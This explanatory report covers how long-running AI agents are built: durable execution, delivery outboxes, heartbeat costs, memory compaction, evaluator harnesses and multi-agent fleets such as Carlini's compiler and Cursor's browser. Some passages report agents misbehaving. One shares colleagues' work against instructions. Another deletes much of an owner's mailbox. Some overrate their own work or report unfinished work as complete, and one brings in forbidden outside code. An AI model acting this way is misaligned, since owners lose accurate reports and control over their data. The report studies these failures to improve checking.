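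The institute's staff shared one Headlong agent, called Audel, for several weeks over Slack, Telegram and a mobile app. Audel started projects that nobody had requested. It reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code and found a model name that should not have been written directly into the program. On its first day it sent someone an audit of eight neglected branches of code, and wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count.

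All of Audel's conversations feed one stream of thought, so one person can learn what another has told it. When someone asked Audel about its work with a colleague, it often described that work, even though the staff had told it not to. The staff now assume that anything they tell Audel reaches the whole team. They haven't studied what happens when two people give it conflicting instructions. They recommend a sandbox and a model account with a spending cap, since the agent thinks around the clock. The institute doesn't report how many of the unprompted projects were useful or what they cost, so it is hard to judge whether continuous thinking is worth the expense.

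### Durable execution

An agent that crashes two minutes into a job can usually start again, but this is much harder if the job takes weeks. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, gives the example of an agent that keeps a manufacturer stocked with parts. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent's process may restart at any point during those weeks.

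With durable execution, the software that runs the agent records the result of each step that involves the outside world. After a crash the program runs again from the beginning, but skips every step that has a recorded result and uses that result instead. Suppose the machine fails while the manager is still considering the price:

1. The program reaches the request for quotes and reads Monday's quotes from the record.
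2. It reaches the model's choice of supplier and reads the original choice.
3. It reaches the approval request, finds that it has already sent one, and doesn't bother the manager again.
4. It finds no recorded answer from the manager, so it goes back to waiting.

The record has to include the model's choice, because a second call might choose a different supplier from the one the manager is considering.

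Cloudflare's agents can use a simpler method, in which the developer decides where the program saves checkpoints and what it does after a crash. If the last checkpoint is marked "prepared", the agent carries out the task, and if it is marked "executed", the agent only marks the task complete. Restate, which sells an alternative, argues in *why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* that checkpoints often leave the developer to build the part that notices a crash and restarts the job. It is right that a crashed program can't restart itself. A crash also erases the count of failed attempts if the program keeps it in memory.

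Both methods leave a gap between an action and the record of it. If the supplier accepts the order and the agent crashes before saving the confirmation, the record shows no completed order, so the agent places a second one. If the agent instead marked the order as complete before sending it, a crash in between would leave it waiting for goods that nobody had ordered. If the agent retries until it has a confirmation, the order goes through at least once but possibly twice.

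The solution is to make the request idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. For example, "set the order to 500 parts" is idempotent, whereas "add 500 parts to the order" adds another 500 each time. An agent can make a purchase idempotent by attaching a unique key, which it creates and saves before the first attempt. If the supplier's system receives the same key again, it returns the original confirmation instead of creating a new order. This works only if the supplier's system supports such keys. *Order Processing with Durability*, the documentation of a software library, shows a program that passes keys to the payment company Stripe and to an email service, so that a second run doesn't charge the customer or send the email again.

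After an error message, a conventional program repeats the same request, but a language model may write a new one, perhaps for 480 parts instead of 500. A key tied to a single tool call wouldn't catch that duplicate, so the key has to identify the job, such as the current restocking of this part.

If the supplier doesn't support keys, the agent can sometimes check what happened before it tries again. The runtime in *your agent framework is a chatbot* does this for code. When it restarts, it checks whether its change reached the shared codebase before the crash. If so, it saves the missing record and doesn't run the agent again. When no automatic check is possible, Akka, which sells a platform for running agents, advises marking the call as unresolved and passing it to a person rather than guessing whether, for example, a payment went through.

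### The outbox

Messages to people can go missing or arrive twice for the same reason. *Agent 回報「完成」之前，先確認訊息到底有沒有送到* (ryanvale, 2026), published on a Taiwanese developer site, describes an agent that compiles a weekly error report and sends it to a review group. One week the report is ready but the sending step times out. The dashboard shows success, and nobody knows whether the group received anything. Running the job again may send the report twice, but treating the timeout as success may mean no one reads it.

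An outbox separates writing a message from delivering it. The agent saves the finished report with its recipient and a version number, and each delivery attempt sends that saved copy, so a retry can't change the text. ryanvale gives each job one of four states: accepted, result ready, delivery confirmed or delivery unknown. After a timeout, the job stays in "delivery unknown" until the software finds the message at its destination or a person checks the group and decides whether to send it again.

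OpenClaw's delivery queue follows much the same rule. Once the queue has accepted a message, it retries delivery itself, and a later wake must not make the agent produce the result again. If OpenClaw can't tell whether a message arrived, the owner should check before resending it, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

The owner also needs a place to find the results. AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot* presents an open-source program that gives background agents a shared inbox, where they report when they finish or get stuck. Approval requests appear there too, so the owner doesn't have to watch a chat window in case the agent stops halfway.

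### Resuming after a crash or a long wait

Durable execution reruns a program, which works best when the program sets the order of the steps. An agent that chooses its steps as it goes can also restart from its session log, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents. The log contains the earlier tool calls and their results, so a replacement harness can rebuild the model's context without repeating the calls. But if the last event is a tool call with no result, the log doesn't show whether the action went through, which is the same problem the stock-ordering agent had.

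The model also has to find out what it was doing, and Cloudflare describes three ways to tell it. The harness can resend the whole conversation, which is simple but means paying to process it all again. It can save a short note before the agent sleeps, saying what to do on success and on failure. Or it can keep a written plan that marks the current step, which Cloudflare considers the most robust choice for long jobs.

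The outside world can change while the agent sleeps. If the supplier's price rises on Wednesday, a replay still returns Monday's quote. The agent has to ask for the price again just before it orders, and go back to the manager if the new price is higher than the approved one. Prakash adds that the supplier may raise the price after the order, ask a question or fail to answer. Durable execution keeps the agent running through these events, but the agent still has to work out how to respond.

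After a crash, an agent should sometimes leave its work unfinished. If the crash interrupted a chat reply more than a few minutes ago, Cloudflare suggests keeping the partial text without continuing it, because a sudden answer to an old question may surprise the user.

The agent's program can also change during the wait. If a developer adds a step between the quotes and the approval while an order is in progress, the replay runs the new program against the old program's record, and the two may not match.

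### What waking costs

An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat wakes 48 times a day. If the model reads 50,000 tokens of instructions, notes and chat history each time, that comes to 2.4 million input tokens a day. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million, one agent costs $19.20 a day and a hundred cost $1,920, or about $57,600 a month, even if they never find anything to do. The output costs almost nothing because the usual reply is a single code word.

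The table compares this with three other arrangements. The 5,000-token context is an assumption.

| Heartbeat | Input tokens per agent per day | One agent, per day | 100 agents, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, 50,000 tokens, no cache | 2.4 million | $19.20 | $1,920 |
| Every 30 minutes, 50,000 tokens, all cached | 2.4 million | $0.48 | $48 |
| Every hour, 50,000 tokens, no cache | 1.2 million | $9.60 | $960 |
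| Every 30 minutes, 5,000 tokens, no cache | 240,000 | $1.92 | $192 |

Caching saves the most money, but only if the cache lasts until the next wake. A half-hourly heartbeat always misses the default five-minute cache, so it needs the more expensive one-hour cache. If each wake renews that cache, reading the 50,000 tokens costs one cent instead of 40. An hourly heartbeat might arrive just after the cache expires. It would then cost 20 times as much per day as the half-hourly one, despite waking the agent half as often. Putting the current time at the top of the prompt would also lose the saving, because the text after it would no longer match the cached version.

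A smaller context saves money with or without a cache. OpenClaw can run each heartbeat in a fresh session without the chat history, though access to that history was a large part of the reason to run heartbeats in the main session. A second setting leaves out the owner's instruction files. Owners can also choose a cheaper model for heartbeats or limit them to certain hours. Running them only from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. cuts the 48 wakes to 26 and the uncached bill to $10.40.

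These figures assume one model call per wake. If the agent finds something to do, each further pass through the loop adds to the cost, though passes within five minutes of each other can use the default cache.

Agents can cost far more when they are working than when they wake with nothing to do. ClawBeat's *Shorter Prompts Are Making Your AI Agents More Expensive* (2026) reports that 100 coding agents run by the team of Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, used 603 billion tokens in one month, at a cost of $1.3 million, or about $2.16 per million tokens. These agents used more than 80 times as many tokens as the hundred idle agents would read in a month. The numbers are rough because ClawBeat's text is a machine-written summary of another newsletter. Heartbeats add little to the bill for a fleet that busy, but they could be most of the bill for a personal assistant with two small jobs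 a day. Its owner would do better with a conventional program that checks the mailbox and calls the model only when there is new mail.

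## How an agent keeps its place and checks its work over many sessions

After a crash, a harness can rebuild the model's context from the session log, but only if the log fits in the context window. A project that takes days produces far more text than fits. The harness must then shorten the conversation or start a new one, and either way the model can no longer see most of its earlier work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer has no memory of the previous shift.

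Larger context windows only partly solve the problem, because models get worse at recalling information as the text in the window grows, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two reasons. The model relates every token to every other token, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many relationships. Its training data contains more short texts than long ones. In July 2026, a developer writing on slhck.info found that context was the main obstacle to handling a whole project in one session, even with windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

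### What each kind of memory loses

Compaction keeps a session going by replacing its older parts with a summary. In Claude Code, the model summarises its own message history, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping redundant tool results. It then continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. A milder version deletes only the raw results of old tool calls. When summarising, the model may drop a detail that seems minor but turns out to matter later. Each further compaction summarises an earlier summary, and Prabaker and Wilson warn in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026) that the content can drift.

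An instruction that the owner gives only once is especially easy to lose. Suppose the owner of the office writes on Monday, "Show me anything about the 2019 fire before you send it." By Wednesday the agent has read a hundred pages of leases and emails, and the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. The summary covers the completed parts of the form, two open questions and the broker's deadline. It omits the instruction, which was one sentence among tens of thousands of tokens and hadn't affected anything yet. On Thursday the broker asks about past claims, and the agent answers without showing the owner first. An OpenClaw agent that deleted much of its owner's mailbox in early 2026 reportedly lost an instruction this way.

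The usual remedy is to keep lasting instructions outside the conversation. OpenClaw keeps them in instruction files, and one harness that Prabaker and Wilson describe regularly puts the original specification back into the agents' sessions. But a rule that the owner mentions in a chat can still be lost unless a person or the agent copies it into such a file.

How much compaction loses also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three Claude models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The Opus models are stronger in general, so better summaries probably explain only part of the gap.

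A context reset goes further than compaction. The harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps. This frees the new agent from a long conversation, but it starts with only the information in the handoff and needs time and tokens to catch up.

An agent can also write notes to files as it works and read them later. It has to choose what to record before it's clear what will be needed, and whatever it leaves out is lost. Anthropic had several models play Pokémon, a long video game, with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the game's second town, and two of its 31 files recorded nearly the same facts about caterpillar-like creatures. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three of the game's badges and had 10 organised files, including a list of lessons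 from its failures. On a web-search test, a notes folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Notes that build up over months won't fit in the context either, so the agent has to search them. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, long-term memory is a set of files that the agent can search with ordinary command-line tools. *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, recommends many small files sorted by topic. The agent finds only what it thinks to look for, so a search for "fire" will miss a note that refers to the fire only as "the 2019 claim". The guide also warns that agents can write to these files by default, so an attacker's text could end up there and the agent could later treat it as trusted memory.

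The session log is complete, but the model can read only a little of it at once, and something has to prompt it to look. Monday's log still contains the instruction about the fire, but on Thursday the agent has no reason to look for it.

### A feature list and a progress file

In November 2025, Anthropic published a design that uses files to carry a long coding project from one session to the next. The company's engineers had found that compaction wasn't enough. When they ran Opus 4.5 in a loop and asked only for a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, the model failed in two ways. Early on, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later, it would start a new session, see that much of the site worked, and declare the job finished.

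The design starts with a setup session, in which an "initializer agent" expands the request into a list of features. For the claude.ai copy there were more than 200. An entry looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "description": "Renaming a chat updates the sidebar",
  "steps": ["Open a chat", "Change its name",
            "Reload the page", "Check the sidebar"],
  "passes": false
}
```

All the features start out marked as failing, so an agent in a later session can't mistake a half-built site for a finished one. The prompt tells later agents to change only the `passes` field in the list, and strongly warns them not to remove or edit tests. Anthropic chose JSON because the model was less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary formatted text file.

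The initializer also writes a script that starts the website on a test server, opens a progress file, and saves a first version of the code in Git, a program that records every version and can restore old ones. Each later session then builds one feature. The files might change as follows in the first of these coding sessions:

| File | After the setup session | After the first coding session |
|---|---|---|
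| Feature list | Over 200 features, all failing | "Start a new chat" now passes |
| Progress file | A note on the setup | A second note, on what the agent built and tested |
| Git history | One saved version | Two saved versions |
| Setup script | Starts the test server | Unchanged |

The second coding session begins with an empty context. The agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file and the Git history, and chooses the most important feature that still fails, such as renaming a chat. Before it writes any code, it runs the setup script, opens the site in an automated browser and sends a chat message. If no reply appears because the previous agent broke something after its last test, the agent first repairs the fault or restores an earlier version, since building on a broken site would probably make things worse. Then it builds the renaming feature, tests it in the browser,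 changes `passes` to true, saves the code in Git and adds a note to the progress file.

The "initializer agent" and the "coding agent" are the same model in the same harness, with the same tools, and differ only in their first prompt. This makes the design easy to copy, and *Long-running Agents* estimates that a developer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. Geoffrey Huntley's related "Ralph Wiggum" technique of July 2025 is even simpler. It repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt, with a fresh session for each task.

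Anthropic reports that browser tests improved the results dramatically, because they exposed faults the agent couldn't see in the code. But ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic gives no completion rates, bug rates or costs. This makes it hard to tell how much each file contributes. Another obvious weakness is that the same agent builds a feature and decides whether it passes.

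### Why agents are poor judges of their own work

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), Anthropic's engineers found that agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good, but it also happens with code. For example, an agent may count a button as finished when clicking it does nothing.

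Having a separate agent check the work helps, though that agent is also a language model and tends to be generous too. In early trials, Rajasekaran's evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real bugs, it decided they weren't serious and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that a person would disagree with, and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grades seemed reasonable, but that was still much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

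The evaluator also needs some independence from the builder. Prabaker and Wilson report that Anthropic got better results when the evaluator didn't see the builder's reasoning, which could pass on the builder's mistaken confidence. Their evaluator gets a structured handoff and the running program. It reports what is wrong with the product, and the builder works out why.

Rajasekaran first tried the arrangement on web pages. One agent designed a page, and an evaluator opened it in a browser and graded its design, originality, craft and functionality. The designer then revised the page or started over, for 5 to 15 rounds. For a Dutch art museum's website, the designer had produced a polished but predictable dark page by round nine. In round ten it scrapped that page and built a three-dimensional gallery, with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

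The grades rose over the rounds but were only a rough guide to quality. Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also shaped the designs, and a phrase about "museum quality" made them look more alike.

### The planner, the generator and the evaluator

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner avoids technical detail because an early mistake in those details would affect everything built on them. Prabaker and Wilson say the November design had this problem, because later sessions had to carry out any bad decision in the long feature list.

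The generator builds the application in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator objects to weak tests or missing cases until the two agree on a contract. They communicate by writing files. After the sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would, checks the database and grades the work on several criteria. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

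Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5, in one sentence, to build a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once with the full harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the game didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness took six hours and cost $200. Its planner specified 16 features in ten sprints, and it produced a playable game, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

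The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator reported, for example, that the rectangle fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the mouse drag, and that the server couldn't reorder animation frames because it treated the word "reorder" as a frame number. According to Prabaker, faults like the second had passed the code's automated tests.

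The comparison covers only one run of each setup, and the single agent stopped after spending less than a twentieth as much as the harness. The harness produced a better program, but the comparison doesn't show how a single agent would have done with $200 and an instruction to keep testing.

Rajasekaran later simplified the harness for Opus 4.6. The new version had no sprints, and the evaluator checked the program only after the generator had finished a complete build. Its test was a music production program that runs in a browser:

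| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three checks cost about $10, or 8% of the total, while the two rounds of building that followed the first two checks cost about $43. The generator had handed over the program without some basic functions. The first check showed that users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, and the second showed that the record button captured no sound.

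### The checker limits the work

An agent running unsupervised stops when its checker finds no more faults, so any fault the checker can't detect stays in the product. Suppose the agent gets 30 of 100 features wrong and the checker catches half of them. Even if every repair works, 15 broken features remain. If the checker keeps missing the same 15, running the agent for another night won't fix them.

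Anthropic's experiments have several blind spots of this kind. In the November design, the browser tool couldn't show the model certain pop-up alerts, and features that used them had more bugs. The evaluator of the music program could operate every control but couldn't hear the result. Listeners liked the program but thought the music was poor.

Harnessa, a hobby project, repeated the comparison between one agent and three on five smaller coding tasks, using the older Claude Sonnet 4. The three-agent version passed four tasks and the single agent passed three, but the three-agent version took 1.8 times as long. With about one run per setup, a difference of one task could easily be chance. The task that only the three-agent version passed was solved on its first attempt, so the evaluator's feedback can't explain the difference, though the planner's specification might.

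Harnessa's evaluator made mistakes in both directions. It gave one program 8 out of 10 for functionality although half of its 22 tests had failed. In another run, the generator fixed a bug and passed all 14 tests, but the harness recorded a failure because the evaluator had written prose instead of the required format. The evaluator also decided which tasks counted as passed, so the totals of four and three are uncertain. Where ordinary tests exist, a harness should run them and not let a model's grade override the results.

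Anthropic now sells a separate grader, called "outcomes", as part of Managed Agents. The developer writes a rubric that describes a good result. The grader, which has its own context window, compares the agent's work with the rubric and identifies what needs to change, and the agent tries again. Anthropic found that this raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Spiral, a writing product from the company Every, uses outcomes to score drafts against editorial principles and the user's own voice, and returns only the drafts that pass. Like any other checker, the grader is limited by its criteria. If the rubric doesn't require the agent to verify the figures in a report, a well-formatted report with wrong figures may pass.

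### Reorganising memory between sessions

A second feature, "dreaming", cleans up notes that have become cluttered or out of date. Anthropic announced it on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’ so they don’t sleep on the job* (2026). Dreaming is a scheduled process that reads past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as repeated mistakes or a team's preferences, and rewrites the memory. Because it compares many sessions, it can find patterns that no single agent has seen. For example, if four agents had each struggled with the same type of file, it could save the solution for all of them.

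Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that completion rates in its tests rose about sixfold with dreaming. The agent must therefore have been completing at most about a sixth of the tasks before, so an agent that already works well has much less to gain. The lessons Harvey mentions are practical, such as how to get around problems with particular file types.

Dreaming can also spread a mistake. If one agent saves a wrong conclusion about a client, and the process treats it as a general lesson, every agent that shares the memory will start from it. Developers can let the process update memory automatically or review the changes first. Review takes time, but the reviewer may know which conclusions are wrong.

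### Which parts of a harness go out of date

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions stop being true as models improve. Context resets are the clearest example. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be near its context limit, which Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction didn't reliably stop this because the agent carried on in the same conversation, so the engineers built a harness that cleared the context window and started again from a handoff.

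When they ran that harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early, and the resets only added work. Rajasekaran removed them and let a single session run with compaction. Prabaker and Wilson say the change came one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The earlier date is more likely because three of Anthropic's written accounts give it, but since the sources disagree, the behaviour may have faded gradually.

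An outdated part of a harness can hurt performance as well as waste money. Many harnesses put every tool result into the model's context, on the assumption that the model needs to read them all. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, the model's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

It is hard to predict which parts of a harness are no longer needed. Rajasekaran first cut the application harness drastically, but couldn't match its earlier results or tell which missing part was to blame. Removing one part at a time worked better. Opus 4.6 could build for two hours without sprints, but without the planner it started coding too soon and made a program with fewer features. The evaluator had become unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone, but still helped with harder ones. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a developer who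 copies the March design today would have to repeat these tests.

Other parts of a harness have little to do with the model's weaknesses. However capable a model is, it reads only what the harness sends it, so something has to store last month's correspondence and choose what to send. Anthropic also expects harnesses to keep enforcing security and cost limits and managing what the user sees. If an agent can send email only by writing a general computer command, the harness receives a line of text that looks like any other command. With a dedicated email tool, the harness can identify the recipient, record the message and hold it for approval. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools especially for actions that are hard to undo.

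Managed Agents reflects this division: Anthropic expects any future agent to need the session log and the sandbox, but not the present harness.

Independent checking belongs partly to both groups. A better model finds more of its own bugs without help, so some evaluators will become unnecessary, as context resets did. But the owner of an overnight agent still needs evidence that the work is sound, and the agent's own report is weak evidence even when it is right. A test that sends a message through the new website, or a query that confirms the order exists, remains useful whichever model did the work.

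## How work is divided among many agents

Rajasekaran's planner, generator and evaluator took turns, so only one agent at a time changed the program. An operator who wants a large job finished sooner can run dozens or hundreds of agents at once. Running that many requires orchestration, which is developers' term for deciding which agent does what, in what order, and how the results fit together.

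### Four ways to organise a fleet

In the simplest fleet, each agent works without information about the others. One fills in an insurance form while another sorts invoices, and their owner collects the results. Anthropic often searches open-source software for security flaws this way, with one agent for each project or file. Programmers also commonly run several agents side by side. By June 2026, the top 1% of daily users inside OpenAI regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day from the company's coding agent, Codex.

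When the parts of a job are connected, a lead agent can divide it up and give each part to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns only its result. For the broker's form, one subagent could read the lease while another searched the city's website, and the forty pages of lease would stay out of the lead's context. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, each subagent can have its own model, prompt and tools. All the agents share the same files, and each subagent keeps its history, so the lead can go back to it with a question. The lead can be a weaker model than its subagents. At Spiral, the writing product, a small Claude Haiku model takes requests and asks follow-up questions, and subagents running the larger Opus write the drafts.

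Subagents can have their own subagents. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a subagent assigned to build a search feature, which starts three others for the data, the logic and the programming interface. The agent at the top never sees the details of their work.

Agents can also work as equals, each claiming tasks from a shared list. Claude Code has an experimental version called agent teams, in which the list records dependencies between tasks, and agents can lock files and message each other. A lead agent writes the list, so the agents are not all equals.

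In the most elaborate arrangement, planners divide the goal into tasks without doing any of them, each worker carries out one task, and a judge decides whether the fleet needs another round of work.

| Arrangement | What passes between agents | Who resolves conflicts | How the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Nothing | Whoever collects the results | Each agent finishes its own task |
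| Lead with subagents | Instructions go down, results come back | The lead | The lead combines the results |
| Equals with a task list | Claims on tasks, sometimes messages | The agent that runs into the conflict | The list runs out or the operator stops the fleet |
| Planners, workers and judges | Tasks go down, reports come back | The workers, or an agent with that job | A judge or the top planner finds nothing left to do |

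### Working copies and merging

If two agents edit the same file directly, the second one to save can wipe out the first one's work. Programmers had this problem long before AI, and they solve it with version control programs such as Git.

Each agent gets its own working copy of the project. When it finishes a change, it records it as a "commit" and pushes it to a shared Git repository. If another agent has pushed something in the meantime, Git rejects the push until the agent merges the newer version into its own copy. To merge, Git compares both versions with the last one they had in common. If one agent changed the top of a file and the other changed the bottom, Git keeps both changes. If both rewrote the same line, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the line should be.

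A merge can also succeed and still break the program. Suppose one agent renames a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. The changes are on different lines, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict, but the new line refers to a function that no longer exists. The tests therefore have to run again after the merge.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what happened when many agents shared one copy of the code. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun and now works at Anthropic, was using a group of Claude agents to translate Bun into Rust. About two minutes in, one agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in the folder. Another agent restored set-aside changes, then ran a command that discards all uncommitted changes. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner told the agents to use Git only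 to commit specific files. He later split them among four copies, with 16 agents in each.

### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes an experiment with agents that worked as equals. He assigned 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It had to be able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

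Each agent had its own container and its own copy of the code. A short script kept starting fresh Claude Code sessions, as in Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" technique. There was no lead agent, and the agents couldn't message each other. Each session usually picked what looked like the next most obvious problem.

The agents used lock files to avoid picking the same job. An agent claimed a job, such as handling "if" statements, by pushing a text file named after the job to the `current_tasks` folder in the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same job at once, Git accepted only one push, and the other agent had to choose a different job. After finishing, the agent merged in the other agents' changes, pushed its own and deleted the lock. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could generally resolve them.

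Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He gathered existing test suites for C compilers, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Long test reports would have filled the agents' context windows, so he cut the output to a few lines and put the rest in a log file. The agents would also spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered all the tests.

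This worked well as long as there were many separate failures, because each agent could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

The agents then got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel is one enormous task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

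Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler that he trusted to be correct. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. Suppose the agents' compiler compiles 50 files and GCC compiles all the others. If the resulting kernel runs, the problem isn't in those 50 files. If it fails, the test can recompile some of the 50 with GCC and repeat the process to narrow down the fault. Each agent worked on a different random selection, so the agents found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

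Carlini also gave some agents permanent specialties. One merged duplicate code, which language models tend to produce a lot of, and another wrote documentation. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the programs it compiled and the overall design.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents, all running Opus 4.6, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. This cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents produced a compiler, written in 100,000 lines of Rust, that could compile a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. It could also compile the database SQLite and the video game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

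It was not a replacement for GCC, however:

- On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up, and this has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took more than 60, so their compiler calls GCC for that step.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration.
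- It failed to compile some projects.
- The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of its own optimisations switched on and all of GCC's switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly couldn't. New features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked, even after he added automatic checks on every commit.

A C compiler suits a fleet unusually well because it comes with decades of tests and a correct program to compare against. Most new products have neither. The agents had no internet access, but their model had probably seen other C compilers in its training data. The experiment is also weaker evidence for leaderless teams than it appears, because when the agents got stuck on the kernel, Carlini had to work out why and invent a new way to split the work.

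### Cursor's experiments with hierarchy

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had been trying to coordinate much larger fleets. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin explains that its engineers also started with agents of equal rank. The agents shared one file that listed what each was doing, and an agent had to lock the file before updating it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, and some updated the file without locking it.

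Carlini's locks probably worked better because each one covered a single task. An agent that failed to remove its lock would have blocked only that task, whereas at Cursor one such agent could hold up all the others.

Cursor then dropped the lock. Any agent could read the file at any time, but an update failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They worked for long periods without making progress.

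The next designs introduced separate roles. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a planner first wrote a complete plan, an executor directed workers to carry it out, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to what the workers discovered. So the engineers merged planning and execution into one agent that ran continuously. It had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was done. But it started sleeping at random, writing code itself and reporting unfinished work as complete.

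In the design that lasted, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. If part of the goal is big enough, the planner starts a subplanner for it, and that subplanner can start others. A worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, the planner that requested the task receives a handoff describing what the worker did, where it departed from the task and any concerns. The planner can respond with new tasks even if it had considered its part finished.

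Cursor's January account describes a judge at the end of each cycle, but according to its later account, the engineers removed the judge because agents had become reasonably good at following instructions through to the end. In both accounts, the engineers removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. Hundreds of workers had to queue for it, and Lin concluded that the workers could handle conflicts themselves.

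#### The browser

Cursor tested the system by having it build a web browser from scratch, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. In an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, Lin said about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with around 300 on each machine. Most commits caused no merge conflict because the planners handed out tasks that rarely overlapped, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

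The engineers let the agents commit broken code. When they had required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the fleet, as agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and interfered with each other. Once the engineers allowed some errors, these appeared and disappeared at a low, steady rate. Lin noted that a finished product would need a separate branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and cleans it up.

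This policy soon caused problems for outsiders who downloaded the browser. Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser failed to compile, with 34 errors. The blogger couldn't find a commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor then fixed the build and added instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on January 19 and got the browser running. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and looked mostly right, with glitches such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

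When Lin demonstrated the browser a few days later, it displayed Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly, with JavaScript switched off. An agent had disabled JavaScript because the engine wasn't ready. Another agent had added a third-party engine so it could keep working without waiting for the agents that were building one. The agents had also used an outside library for part of the page layout, so the browser wasn't built entirely from scratch. Lin blamed his own instructions, which hadn't said what the agents should write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries.

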